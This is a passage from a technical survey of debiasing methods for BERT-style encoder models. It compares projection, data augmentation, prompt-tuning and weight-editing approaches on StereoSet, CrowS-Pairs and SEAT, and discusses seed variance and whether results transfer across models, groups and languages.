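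LEACE (2023) needs only one step. It uses the averages and covariances of the vectors to calculate a projection that gives every group the same average vector. No linear classifier can then predict the group better than by guessing. Of the projections that achieve this, LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the group after any of these methods.

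### The 2021 comparison

Meade and colleagues tested CDA, INLP and SentDebias on the same models, along with two other methods, dropout and Self-Debias. The dropout method continues pretraining on ordinary Wikipedia text while randomly switching off more of the network at each step. Webster and colleagues had found that this weakens gendered associations. Self-Debias runs the model again with added text that encourages discrimination, then lowers the probability of any word that the added text made more likely.

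These are the results for the base-size BERT. The ideal bias score is 50, and each score comes from a model debiased for the group being scored. The last two columns are for the models debiased for gender.

| Method | StereoSet: gender | race | religion | CrowS-Pairs: gender | race | religion | Pseudo-perplexity | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 4.5 | 84.2 |
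| CDA | 59.6 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 4.1 | 83.1 |
| Dropout | 60.7 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 55.2 | 4.2 | 83.0 |
| INLP | 57.3 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 51.2 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 6.2 | 80.6 |
| SentDebias | 59.4 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 4.5 | 84.2 |
| Self-Debias | 59.3 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 5.5 | 84.1 |

Pseudo-perplexity measures how badly the model predicts hidden words in ordinary text. A value of 4.5 means the model typically gives the correct word a probability of about 1/4.5, or 22%. With INLP, that probability falls to 16%.

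INLP did best on gender but reduced the model's language ability. It lowered BERT's average gender score on SEAT from 0.62 to 0.20, while SentDebias lowered it to 0.43 and CDA raised it to 0.72. Beyond gender, INLP and SentDebias each made three of the four scores worse. INLP raised the race score on CrowS-Pairs by 5.6 points, or 29 of the 516 pairs. Removing a direction may work better for gender because "he" and "she" differ in little besides gender, while the words for race and religion also name continents and buildings.

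Self-Debias and CDA were the only methods that improved all six scores. Self-Debias's gains were at least as large as CDA's on every score, and Meade and colleagues judged it the strongest method. But Self-Debias changes only the output probabilities, so it can't help a classifier or a search engine built on BERT's vectors.

It's unclear how much of CDA's effect came from the swaps. The dropout models had extra training on Wikipedia without any swaps, and they did about as well as the CDA models on SEAT's tests for biases other than gender. BERT's average for race fell from 0.62 to 0.57 with CDA and to 0.55 with dropout. For GPT-2, CDA cut the religion average from 0.38 to 0.14, and dropout cut it to 0.13. A third model with extra training on unchanged text and normal dropout would show whether either technique adds anything beyond the extra training.

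### Training with a different objective

Context-Debias, which Kaneko and Bollegala introduced in 2021, fine-tunes the model so that the vectors of neutral words such as "science" carry no information about gender. One term of its loss penalises the inner products between the vectors of neutral words and those of gendered words, and is lowest when the vectors are at right angles. A second term penalises changes to the model's original vectors.

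In *ADEPT*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2022) ran Context-Debias, with its published settings, on the large BERT. The overall stereotype score on StereoSet fell from 58.2 to 51.5, but the language score fell from 84.2 to 58.0. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the model choosing at random. After fine-tuning, the debiased model scored 70.3 on recognising paraphrases, compared with 83.1 for the original. Its scores on all three SEAT tests moved further from zero.

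The objective may explain the damage. "Nurse" and "he" both refer to people, so they share some meaning apart from any stereotype. Putting their vectors at right angles removes that shared meaning too, whereas the projection methods remove only the directions that distinguish "he" from "she". A plot by Yang and colleagues shows neutral words and gendered words splitting into separate clusters. However, Kaneko and Bollegala had found in their own test, on a large sentence-comparison task, that the model still captured meaning, so the problem may instead be that the published settings suit the large BERT badly.

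#### TriCon-Fair

*TriCon-Fair* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, November 2025) proposed training on sets of three sentences, called the anchor, the positive and the negative. The anchor is the more stereotyped sentence of a CrowS-Pairs pair, and the positive is the other sentence, which differs only in the group. A language model writes the negative by changing a detail of the anchor other than the group, such as a profession, so that the new sentence still reinforces a stereotype. Automatic filters then remove triplets with toxic text or a poorly matched pair.

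Let $s_+$ be the cosine similarity between the vectors of the anchor and the positive, and $s_-$ the similarity between those of the anchor and the negative. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{s_+ - 0.5}{0.05}\right) - \beta \log\left(1 - \sigma\left(\frac{s_- - 0.2}{0.05}\right)\right) + L_{\text{LM}}$$

where $\beta$ is a weight and $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the model's usual training loss. The first term is 2.13 when $s_+$ is 0.4 and only 0.13 when it is 0.6, so training pulls the anchor and positive together until their similarity is safely above 0.5. The second term pushes the anchor and negative apart until theirs is below 0.2. Each term depends on one similarity, whereas in a contrastive loss like CCPA's, the pull within a pair depends on how similar the other sentences are.

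The anchor and the negative are both stereotypes, so it isn't obvious why the negative should reduce bias. It may mainly stop the model from giving every sentence the same vector.

Lyu and colleagues trained on CrowS-Pairs and tested on StereoSet:

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Language score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 84.2 | 69.0 |
| with TriCon-Fair | 55.7 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 82.9 | 72.1 |
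| ALBERT | 59.9 | 57.5 | 60.3 | 89.8 | 73.2 |
| with TriCon-Fair | 56.3 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 86.7 | 76.1 |

BERT's race score hardly changed, although race is the largest category in CrowS-Pairs. In Lyu and colleagues' table, their method has the third-best ICAT on BERT, behind Self-Debias (72.4) and MABEL (73.1), although they write that it is best or second-best on every model. MABEL is an earlier contrastive method with results only for gender. After fine-tuning, BERT's accuracy on two GLUE tasks was within 0.3 points of the original.

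They also tested parts of the loss separately. Using pairs instead of triplets made BERT's gender score 1.4 points worse, at 57.1. That difference is smaller than the 1.9-point margin of error that Drechsel and Herbold calculated for a single score on this test, so the evidence for triplets is weak. Without $L_{\text{LM}}$, the gender score was almost the same but the language score fell to 80.1. The size of this drop is uncertain because the complete method has a language score of 84.2 in this experiment and 82.9 in the main results.

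### Training a small added part

Each of the retraining methods above produces a new copy of the whole model and risks damaging what the model learned in pretraining. One can instead freeze the original parameters and train a small set of new ones, which can be removed to restore the original model exactly.

ADELE, a 2021 method, adds adapters to BERT's layers. An adapter is a small network that typically compresses each vector into fewer numbers and then expands it again. ADELE freezes BERT's original weights and uses CDA to train only the adapters, which learn to predict hidden words in text where group words have been swapped. An adapter that compresses 768 numbers to 48 has about 74,000 weights, so putting one in each of BERT's twelve layers would add about 0.9 million weights, or 0.8% of the model's size.

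ADEPT, like CCPA, uses a prompt made of learned vectors. For the large BERT model, Yang and colleagues trained 1.97 million parameters, about 0.6% of the total, and froze the other 335 million. The 1.97 million figure is consistent with 40 prompt positions, each with two vectors of 1,024 numbers in each of the 24 layers.

The method first averages the model's vectors for male words over thousands of natural sentences, and does the same for female words. If $e_a$ is the average for gender $a$ and $e_j$ is the vector of neutral word $j$, it converts the distances between them into probabilities:

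$$p(j \mid a) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert e_a - e_j \rVert^2 / 2\rho^2\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(-\lVert e_a - e_k \rVert^2 / 2\rho^2\right)}$$

A neutral word close to the male average gets a high probability in the male distribution, and $\rho$ sets how quickly that probability falls with distance. Training lowers the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the male and female distributions, and a second term keeps the model's vectors close to the originals. "Nurse" can therefore stay close to both "he" and "she", as long as it is equally close to each, relative to other neutral words. Context-Debias would push it away from both.

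ADEPT moved the large BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 55.7 to 48.9 and its overall StereoSet score from 58.2 to 55.4, while the language score barely changed, at 83.9. The SEAT results were mixed, as one test's score fell from 0.37 to 0.12 and another's went from 0.42 to −0.57. Yang and colleagues used the prompt after 500 training steps for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and after ten passes through the data for SEAT and GLUE, so no single model achieved all of these scores. ADEPT trained under 1% of the parameters and was at least as effective as fine-tuning the whole model with the same loss, which gave 52.3 on CrowS-Pairs and 57.7 on StereoSet.

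*Prompting Fairness* (Chisca, Rad and Lemnaru, 2024) trains even fewer parameters. It adds three trained vectors in front of the input, which for base-size BERT amount to 2,304 numbers, or about 0.002% of the model. Training took half an hour on a cheap graphics card. The loss compares each group's completions with the original model's average over the groups, which anchors the result to the original model in a way that Auto-Debias does not. It also counts all words outside the list as one possible completion, which stops the model from moving all its probability to them. For 15 pairs of gendered words, each group keeps its own word, so the model can still predict "waiter" for men and "waitress" for women, but with equal probability.

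Chisca and colleagues repeated the training at least five times for each way of initialising the prompt. For BERT, starting from female words worked best, lowering the average SEAT score from 0.62 to 0.33 ± 0.07 and the StereoSet gender score from 60.3 to 58.5 ± 0.7. For RoBERTa, neutral words worked best, lowering the StereoSet score from 66.3 to 63.9 ± 0.6. Neither model's language score fell by more than 0.02 points. The margins cover variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from the limited number of test items. The best initialisation was also chosen using the test results, so these figures slightly overstate the improvement.

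### Calculating a change to the weights

GRADIEND, which Drechsel and Herbold presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, edits the existing weights. It is based on the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the penalty for a prediction. The training steps are:

1. Take a sentence in which a name determines a blanked pronoun, such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could."
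2. Compute the gradient of the penalty with the factual word, "she", as the correct answer. Call it $\nabla_+$.
3. Compute the gradient with the swapped word, "he", as the correct answer. Call it $\nabla_-$.
4. Subtract the second from the first to get $\nabla_\pm = \nabla_+ - \nabla_-$.
5. Feed $\nabla_+$ into an encoder that compresses it to one number $h$, and have a decoder predict $\nabla_\pm$ from that number.

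#### Why it compares two gradients

Most of a gradient has nothing to do with gender. It also contains whatever would make the model better at predicting a pronoun in this position. Subtracting cancels that part. Suppose the model gives "she" 0.7, "he" 0.2 and "they" 0.1. The gradient of the penalty with respect to each word's score is the word's probability, minus 1 if it is the correct answer:

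| Word | "She" correct | "He" correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | −0.3 | 0.7 | −1 |
| he | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1 |
| they | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only the two pronouns remain. Passing this back through the network gives the difference for the weights, which we can also write as

$$\nabla_\pm = \nabla\left[-\log p(\text{she})\right] - \nabla\left[-\log p(\text{he})\right] = \nabla \log \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

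Moving the weights in the direction of the difference makes "he" more likely relative to "she" in a sentence about Alice. In a sentence about Bob, "he" is the factual word, so moving them in the direction of the difference makes "she" more likely.

#### From gradients to one number and back

The encoder and decoder are very simple:

$$h = \tanh\left(W_e \cdot \nabla_+ + b_e\right), \qquad \mathrm{dec}(h) = h\, W_d + b_d$$

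$W_e$, $W_d$ and $b_d$ each have one entry for every weight that GRADIEND can edit, so GRADIEND has about three times as many parameters as the model it edits. It does not edit the layer that scores words for the blank, so that the edit reaches the rest of the model. Training minimises the squared error between $\mathrm{dec}(h)$ and $\nabla_\pm$.

The tanh function keeps $h$ between −1 and 1. After training, sentences about women give values near 1 and those about men give values near −1. On new sentences, the correlation between $h$ and gender was 0.96 for the base-size BERT and 1.00 for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Blanked words unrelated to gender mostly gave values near zero, although the encoder had never seen any in training. One of three training runs on the base-size BERT failed to converge, so Drechsel and Herbold trained three versions for each model and kept the one that best separated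 the genders on validation data.

To edit the model, one chooses a value of $h$ and a step size $\alpha$ and adds the decoded change to the old weights $W$:

$$\widetilde{W} = W + \alpha \, \mathrm{dec}(h)$$

The formula for the decoder shows what this does. Let $d_F$ be the average of $\nabla_\pm$ over sentences about women, and $d_M$ the average over sentences about men. If $h$ is exactly 1 for women and −1 for men, the best fit is

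$$W_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_F - d_M), \qquad b_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_F + d_M)$$

$W_d$ makes a model more male-leaning by pushing towards "he" in every sentence, or more female-leaning if we reverse its sign. $b_d$ pushes towards "he" after women's names and "she" after men's, which weakens the link between names and pronouns. For the base-size BERT, Drechsel and Herbold selected $h = 0$, which leaves only $b_d$.

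The link between "Alice" and "she" is factual gender information. GRADIEND is meant to reduce stereotypes by weakening this link, since the two presumably depend on some of the same weights. Limisiewicz and Mareček's results suggest that this may also make the model's pronouns less accurate.

#### Choosing the size of the change

Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of $h$ and $\alpha$ for each model. To choose among them, they used 500 stereotyped sentences from GPT-4o, such as "My friend, ___, loves taking care of babies." They added up the probabilities of female names, $P(F)$, and male names, $P(M)$, and picked the combination with the highest value of

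$$\text{language accuracy} \times \operatorname{mean}\left[\left(1 - |P(F) - P(M)|\right)\left(P(F) + P(M)\right)\right]$$

The last factor excludes models that stop predicting names altogether. Accuracy is measured on sentences without names or gendered words, so it doesn't reflect damage to pronoun predictions.

Dividing the published scores by the other two factors gives a rough estimate of the average gap between $P(F)$ and $P(M)$. The gap fell from about 0.32 to 0.20 in the base-size BERT and from about 0.62 to 0.30 in the large RoBERTa, but stayed at about 0.12 in DistilBERT. These scores come from the same sentences used to choose the setting, so the improvements would probably be smaller on other sentences.

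#### Results on separate tests

The table gives StereoSet gender scores, with 95% confidence intervals where Drechsel and Herbold report them legibly for that version of the model:

| Model | Original | With GRADIEND |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 61.2 ± 1.9 | 60.5 ± 1.9 |
| BERT large | 61.3 ± 1.9 | 55.7 ± 2.0 |
| DistilBERT | 59.2 ± 2.0 | 58.9 |
| RoBERTa large | 66.8 ± 1.9 | 63.9 |

Only the large BERT improved by clearly more than the uncertainty, but its SEAT score didn't improve (0.52 ± 0.26 before and 0.55 ± 0.13 after). Its language score fell by 1.3 points, and the base-size BERT's fell by 0.4.

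GRADIEND worked better in combination with INLP. RoBERTa's StereoSet score was 62.7 ± 1.9 with INLP alone and 60.5 ± 1.9 with both, and its SEAT score fell from 0.58 ± 0.17 to 0.33 ± 0.13. For both RoBERTa and GPT-2, combining the methods reduced the StereoSet score by almost the sum of their separate reductions. This suggests that editing the weights (GRADIEND) and projecting the vectors (INLP) remove partly different biases.

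### What the newer comparison changes

Drechsel and Herbold compared GRADIEND with earlier methods on seven models, three of them decoders. They ranked the methods for each model on StereoSet and SEAT, and averaged the ranks on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). These are some of the results for gender:

| Method | Average rank | Change in StereoSet language score |
|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND and INLP | 0.88 | −0.4 |
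| CDA and INLP | 0.75 | +1.0 |
| INLP | 0.67 | +0.1 |
| SentDebias | 0.60 | −0.5 |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 | −0.7 |
| CDA | 0.44 | +0.2 |
| Self-Debias | 0.41 | −9.7 |
| LEACE | 0.36 | −0.5 |
| Original model | 0.17 | – |

CDA's results leave out the two Llama models because further pretraining would have taken too much compute. Self-Debias has no SEAT score, so its rank is based on StereoSet alone.

The comparison confirms that INLP is one of the best single methods for gender and suggests that its damage to BERT's language ability in 2021 was not typical, since the average language score over the seven models did not fall. Self-Debias looks much worse than it did in 2021. LEACE has the strongest mathematical guarantee of the projection methods but ranks far below INLP. This may be because LEACE removes as little as it can, while INLP's many rounds also remove directions only loosely related to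 gender.

For race and religion, the newer results are as discouraging as the old ones. No method produced a statistically significant improvement on SEAT for either. On race, the best version of GRADIEND improved the StereoSet ranking but lowered the language score by 5.5 points. Drechsel and Herbold partly blame their training data, which they hadn't checked for ambiguous words as carefully as the gender data. Each version of GRADIEND also covers only two groups, so the one for Black and white people doesn't directly address bias involving Asian people.

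The confidence intervals also weaken some of the older claims. In Meade and colleagues' study, for example, INLP's three-point improvement on StereoSet is smaller than the combined margins of error of the two scores. Few single methods improve scores enough that the intervals don't overlap, though this is a strict standard because both models answer the same items.

Drechsel and Herbold also built two deliberately biased versions of each model. The female-biased version of the base-size BERT gave female names 95% of the probability on the GPT-4o sentences and male names 3%. Its StereoSet score was 59.0, slightly better than the 60.5 of the version meant to be fair. Over all seven models, the female-biased versions had an average rank of 0.36 and the male-biased ones 0.32, compared with 0.17 for the originals. Drechsel and Herbold conclude that every method, including the two designed to add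 bias, made the models less biased according to these tests. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that a model treats men and women more equally.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what a developer has to supply and in how the result runs:

| Method | Words and text | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| CDA | Matched group words and a large corpus | Retrains all weights |
| SentDebias, INLP, LEACE | Group words and sentences that contain them | Reads and changes vectors whenever the model runs |
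| Context-Debias | Group words, neutral words and natural sentences | Retrains all weights |
| TriCon-Fair | Pairs of stereotyped sentences and a language model to write negatives | Retrains the model |
| ADELE | Matched group words and a large corpus | Trains adapters, with the original weights frozen |
| ADEPT | Group words, neutral words and about 110,000 sentences | Trains a prompt, with the original weights frozen |
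| GRADIEND for gender | 1,398 names, 27,031 filtered sentences and 500 stereotyped ones | Computes gradients for nearly all weights, then edits them |

CDA, Context-Debias, TriCon-Fair and GRADIEND produce an ordinary model file that existing software can load. The projection methods, adapters and trained prompts need extra code wherever the model runs. Preparing GRADIEND for the base-size BERT takes about 270 GB of storage for the gradients used to check its progress, but developers can delete these once they have edited the weights. Someone who can only send text to a model and read its output probabilities can use only Self-Debias, which doesn't help with the classification and search that most encoders do.

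## Whether reductions carry over to other models, groups and languages

A developer who reads that a method reduced bias in BERT may want to use it on another model, or for a group that the paper didn't cover. That plan could rest on any of three claims:

1. The recipe works when someone runs it again from the start on each new model.
2. What the recipe produced on one model, such as a set of prompts or an edit to the weights, also works on another.
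3. A model treated for one group improves for other groups too.

Most papers test only whether a debiasing method can be repeated from scratch in a new setting. Drechsel and Herbold, for example, trained GRADIEND separately for each model, and of their four encoders, only the large BERT clearly improved on StereoSet.

### Rerunning a recipe on four encoders

Gandhi and colleagues ran their method, RobustDebias, on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT. It fine-tunes a model to predict hidden words, but changes which mistakes count. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all sentences. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) sorts the sentences into groups and lowers the loss on whichever group the model handles worst:

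$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \operatorname{mean}_{x \in g} \, \ell(x; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell(x;\theta)$ for its loss on sentence $x$. Suppose 80% of the sentences are about gender, with an average loss of 1, and 20% are about religion, with an average loss of 3. The overall average is 1.4. A change that lowered the loss on gender by 0.5 and raised the loss on religion by 1 would bring the average down to 1.2, so ordinary training would accept it. DRO would not, because the worst group's loss would rise from 3 to 4.

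A "group" here means sentences of one kind, such as those about religion, not a group of people. The loss doesn't compare "he" with "she", so it isn't obvious why the loss should make their completions more alike.

RobustDebias forms the groups itself, using a small added network that sorts the sentences into six groups by their vectors, with extra weight for kinds of bias that are rare in the data. The method then uses only the six largest losses in each group. With 32 sentences per batch, a group has about five on average, so this step may often keep all of them.

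The training sentences came from HolisticBias, a dataset that combines descriptions with nouns for people in questions such as "What do you think of middle aged dads?" Gandhi and colleagues hid the noun. Their main experiment used 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion. The table compares ordinary training on these sentences with RobustDebias:

| Model | StereoSet bias: ordinary | RobustDebias | Language score: ordinary | RobustDebias | SEAT, gender: ordinary | RobustDebias |
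|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2 | 52.3 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 54.9 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| DistilBERT | 59.2 | 53.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| ALBERT | 62.4 | 55.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

On every model, StereoSet scores were 5 to 10 points closer to parity than after ordinary training on the same data, with no loss of language ability. StereoSet has thousands of items, so the choice of items can't explain differences of that size. Ordinary training may itself have changed the bias, and the paper has no results for untreated models to compare against.

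Random variation in training is harder to rule out. Gandhi and colleagues write in their results section that they fine-tuned each model once per method, but their appendix describes the results as averages over five seeds. They give no margins of error, and some of the CrowS-Pairs scores suggest that the margins would be wide. With ordinary training, ALBERT's race score fell from 69.9 to 35.3 when the researchers added sentences about body type, age and ability to the training data, a difference of about 178 of the 516 pairs. With RobustDebias, the corresponding scores were much closer, at 52.1 and 47.7.

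### A large reduction on familiar occupations

In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (November 2025), Hossain, Haque and colleagues reported much larger reductions from counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). They collected news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations, and added a copy of each with the other pronoun. They continued pretraining for 200 passes over these six to seven thousand sentences. They trained separate models on sentences with "his" or "her" and on sentences with names.

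Their bias score, MALoR (mean absolute log of ratio), compares the two pronouns in templates such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer":

$$\mathrm{MALoR} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p_{ij}(\text{he})}{p_{ij}(\text{she})} \right|$$

There are $M = 60$ occupations and $N = 51$ templates. A score of 1.27 means that one pronoun is typically 2.4 times as probable as the other, and a score of 0.08 means that it is 6% more probable. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs:

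| Words compared | BERT base, before | After | BERT large, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he, she | 1.27 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.15 ± 0.07 |
| his, her | 2.51 | 0.36 ± 0.12 | 2.55 | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
| male, female names | 1.37 | 0.44 ± 0.07 | 1.82 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |

Hossain and colleagues chose the training sentences using the same 60 occupations that appear in the test. They also tracked MALoR during training to see when it levelled off. The result shows that BERT can learn to treat these occupations equally, but not that it would do the same for others. Leaving 20 occupations out of the training sentences and testing on those would show whether it does. Some of the effect would probably carry over, because training on the swapped sentences pushes the pronouns towards equal probability whatever the occupation. But such a general change could also affect sentences like "Mary said that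 ___ was late", where the pronouns shouldn't be equally probable, and the study doesn't test for that.

MALoR doesn't correct for base rates either, so part of the drop from 1.27 could come from the model losing a general preference for one pronoun.

#### Why RoBERTa and ALBERT are missing

Hossain and colleagues did not debias RoBERTa or ALBERT because they found that these models' vocabularies lack many of the occupations and names. Both tokenisers split "engineer", for instance, into "engine" and a remainder. This rules out any test that puts the occupation in a single blank, but it doesn't obviously rule out CDA, since training on hidden tokens also works with pieces of words. It also doesn't prevent comparing "he" with "she", which they did for both families (1.64 for the base-size RoBERTa and 0.62 for ALBERT). RoBERTa's vocabulary stores most common words together with the space before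 them, so a word can look absent when looked up without the space and still be a single token in the middle of a sentence.

#### The accuracy check

To check for damage, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the debiased models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using ten debiased versions of each model. They found no significant change in accuracy, but they set the threshold for significance at 0.01, and four of their nine p-values are between 0.01 and the more usual 0.05. Three of those four changes are gains, and the other is a drop in the base-size BERT's accuracy from 92.3% to 92.1%, or about two of the 872 validation reviews. One of the gains is DistilBERT's reported rise from 0.9048 to 0.9806, but the second figure is almost certainly a misprint for 0.9086, which would fit the p-value given. Debiasing therefore did little harm on this task. But classifying the sentiment of reviews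 hardly requires an understanding of gender, and Hossain and colleagues don't report how well the models still predict hidden words.

### Moving prompts and edits between models

Neither study applies something made for one model to another. Whether that is possible depends on what is being transferred. The prompts that Auto-Debias found on BERT are text, so they could be used in RoBERTa unchanged. One could compare their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) there with that of RoBERTa's own best prompts, then train on each set in turn. A trained prompt like ADEPT's is a list of vectors that have meaning only in the model it was trained with. GRADIEND's edit is a list of changes to individual weights, and the same weight doesn't serve the same purpose even in two BERT models that differ only in their random seed.

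Prompts found by search would probably lose some of their effect on another model, because the search selects for extreme results, which may partly come from quirks of the original model. Experiments with random seeds show how large such quirks can be.

### Random seeds

A seed sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training text. Aribandi and colleagues pretrained BERT five times in each of two sizes, changing only the seed, and ran the standard bias tests on all ten models. On many test items, three of the five models preferred one sentence and two preferred the other. These are some of the averages, with standard deviations across the five seeds:

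| Test | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 58.2 ± 2.5 | 61.1 ± 1.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 54.4 ± 4.7 | 55.9 ± 2.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 68.9 ± 8.0 | 72.2 ± 2.1 |
| StereoSet, gender | 59.1 ± 0.7 | 62.4 ± 2.0 |
| StereoSet, religion | 51.8 ± 2.8 | 54.4 ± 3.3 |
| Accuracy on film reviews | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 0.3 |

The race scores of base-size models from the same recipe had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so two such models would typically differ by 5 to 7 points, as much as many of the reductions that debiasing papers report. SEAT was even less stable, and on some of its tests the direction of the bias depended on the seed. Accuracy on film reviews hardly varied, so a developer couldn't tell from ordinary task results that two models had different biases.

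Debiasing can have a real effect even when scores vary between seeds. Researchers usually compare the same pretrained model before and after debiasing, which cancels much of that variation. Suppose three models have race scores of 50, 55 and 60, and debiasing brings them to 47, 52 and 57. The scores differ by up to 10 points between models, but each model improved by 3. A result from only one model can't show whether others would improve by 3 points, by 10 or not at all.

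Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made this easier to test by releasing 25 base-size BERT models that differ only in their seeds. Pretraining each one took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips, which is more than most bias researchers can afford. The paper also describes a way to estimate the uncertainty of a debiasing result:

1. Debias every model, and score it before and after.
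2. Draw 25 models at random from the 25, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Draw a new set of test items in the same way.
3. Calculate the average change for this sample.
4. Repeat many times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error.

Because the procedure resamples both models and test items, the margin of error accounts for chance variation in both. Sellam and colleagues applied it to CDA and found that further training on gender-swapped text reduced a measure of gender bias for most but not all seeds. A researcher who had tried CDA on only one of the seeds where bias didn't fall might have concluded that it doesn't work.

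### Model size and newer encoders

In Aribandi and colleagues' experiment, the large BERT had a higher average bias score than the base size in all nine categories of CrowS-Pairs and all four of StereoSet. Few of these differences are much larger than the variation between seeds, but the pattern is clear because all 13 go in the same direction. Other model families didn't follow this pattern on Hossain and colleagues' he-she score. The large BERT was again worse than the base size, but the large RoBERTa was better than its base size (0.79 compared with 1.64), as was the large ALBERT (0.25 compared with 0.62). Those comparisons use one model of each size, so variation between seeds could account for some of the disagreement.

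All of these models date from 2018 or 2019. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on newer encoders. It introduces Ettin, a family of models trained by reproducing ModernBERT's recipe with public data. At each size, Ettin has an encoder and a decoder with the same architecture, trained on the same text. The two differ only in the training task and in whether the model can use the words on both sides of a given word.

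Weller and colleagues had the models choose pronouns in sentences from WinoGender, which describe people in various occupations. The encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders did. Both kinds of model chose male pronouns more often than female ones, and this tendency was slightly stronger in the decoders. Female pronouns became more frequent as model size increased, steadily in the decoders and unevenly in the encoders.

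The difference between encoders and decoders can't come from the training text, which was identical, but it might come from the test format, because the encoders filled a blank while the decoders compared whole sentences. The test measures a model's overall preference for male pronouns, which is weak evidence about stereotypes. Half of the sentences have a stereotypically male answer and half a stereotypically female one, so a model that followed every stereotype would choose "he" and "she" equally often. Weller and colleagues did not try to debias the models, but they released more than 200 snapshots from training, so others could test one debiasing method across model sizes and on matched encoders and decoders.

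### Other languages

A method written for English may not work in languages such as Greek and French, where adjectives change with gender. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (BehnamGhader and Milios, 2022) builds templates that change every affected word, and uses them to compare English, Greek and Persian versions of BERT. Its score is the variance of a sentence's log probability across group words, averaged over templates and attribute words, so it is zero if the group word makes no difference.

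| Kind of bias | English | Greek | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.63 | 6.46 | 0.48 |
| Gender, templates from Greek Reddit posts | 5.43 | 8.23 | 1.34 |
| Religion | 4.19 | 17.14 | 20.25 |
| Ethnicity | 4.28 | 6.36 | 10.44 |

BehnamGhader and Milios suggest that the Greek and Persian models are more biased because their training data included social media and forum posts, whereas English BERT was trained on books and encyclopedia articles. They may be right, but the scores aren't really comparable between languages. The probability of a sentence includes the probability of the group word itself, so a language whose list contains rare words gets a higher score. In Greek, the altered adjectives also add to the variance. Changing the templates alone raised the English gender score from 0.63 to 5.43.

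BehnamGhader and Milios's findings about individual words matter more for debiasing. The Persian model linked "Americans" strongly with negative adjectives, but not "people from the United States". They explain that Iranian media mostly use "Americans" to mean the US government. For Israel, "people from Israel" had the stronger associations. An equalising loss built on a translated list of nationalities would therefore train on the wrong phrase for one of these countries. The associations also differ between languages, as the English and Greek models tied "hysterical" to women much more strongly than the Persian model did.

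Some evidence suggests that debiasing a multilingual model in one language can reduce its bias in another. BehnamGhader and Milios cite earlier work in which English training data helped reduce gender bias in the Chinese output of multilingual BERT. Hossain and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Ahn and Oh that reduced ethnic bias in Korean and Turkish models by aligning their word vectors with those of a less biased English model. This method is close to transferring a correction from one model to another, but it requires a model that is already less biased.

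### Treating one group and testing others

After Lan and colleagues trained HEIMAT on gender and race, BERT's scores moved closer to parity in five of seven other CrowS-Pairs categories. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025), a larger study of decoders, found mostly the opposite. Treating a model for one kind of bias sometimes reduced that bias, but it frequently increased others or made the model less coherent. The study tested four methods on ten models with one to seven billion parameters, using StereoSet's items about gender, profession, race and religion. Two methods remove a direction from the model's vectors, one at a single layer and the other at the last five. A third adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype, and the fourth, BiasEdit, changes some of the weights.

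It may seem odd that removing information about gender could make a model more biased about race. A small example shows how it can happen. Let $d$ be the difference between a model's vectors for two racial groups, and let $w$ be the vector it uses to score some word, so that the word's score differs between the groups by $d \cdot w$. Removing a gender direction $g$ of length 1 changes that difference to

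$$d \cdot w - (d \cdot g)(w \cdot g)$$

If $d$ = (0.5, 1), $w$ = (−1, 0.5) and $g$ = (1, 0), the original difference is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the new one is 0.5. The word had two associations with race that cancelled out, and the treatment removed one of them. In other cases the treatment can remove a racial difference, so there is no general rule about which way other biases will move.

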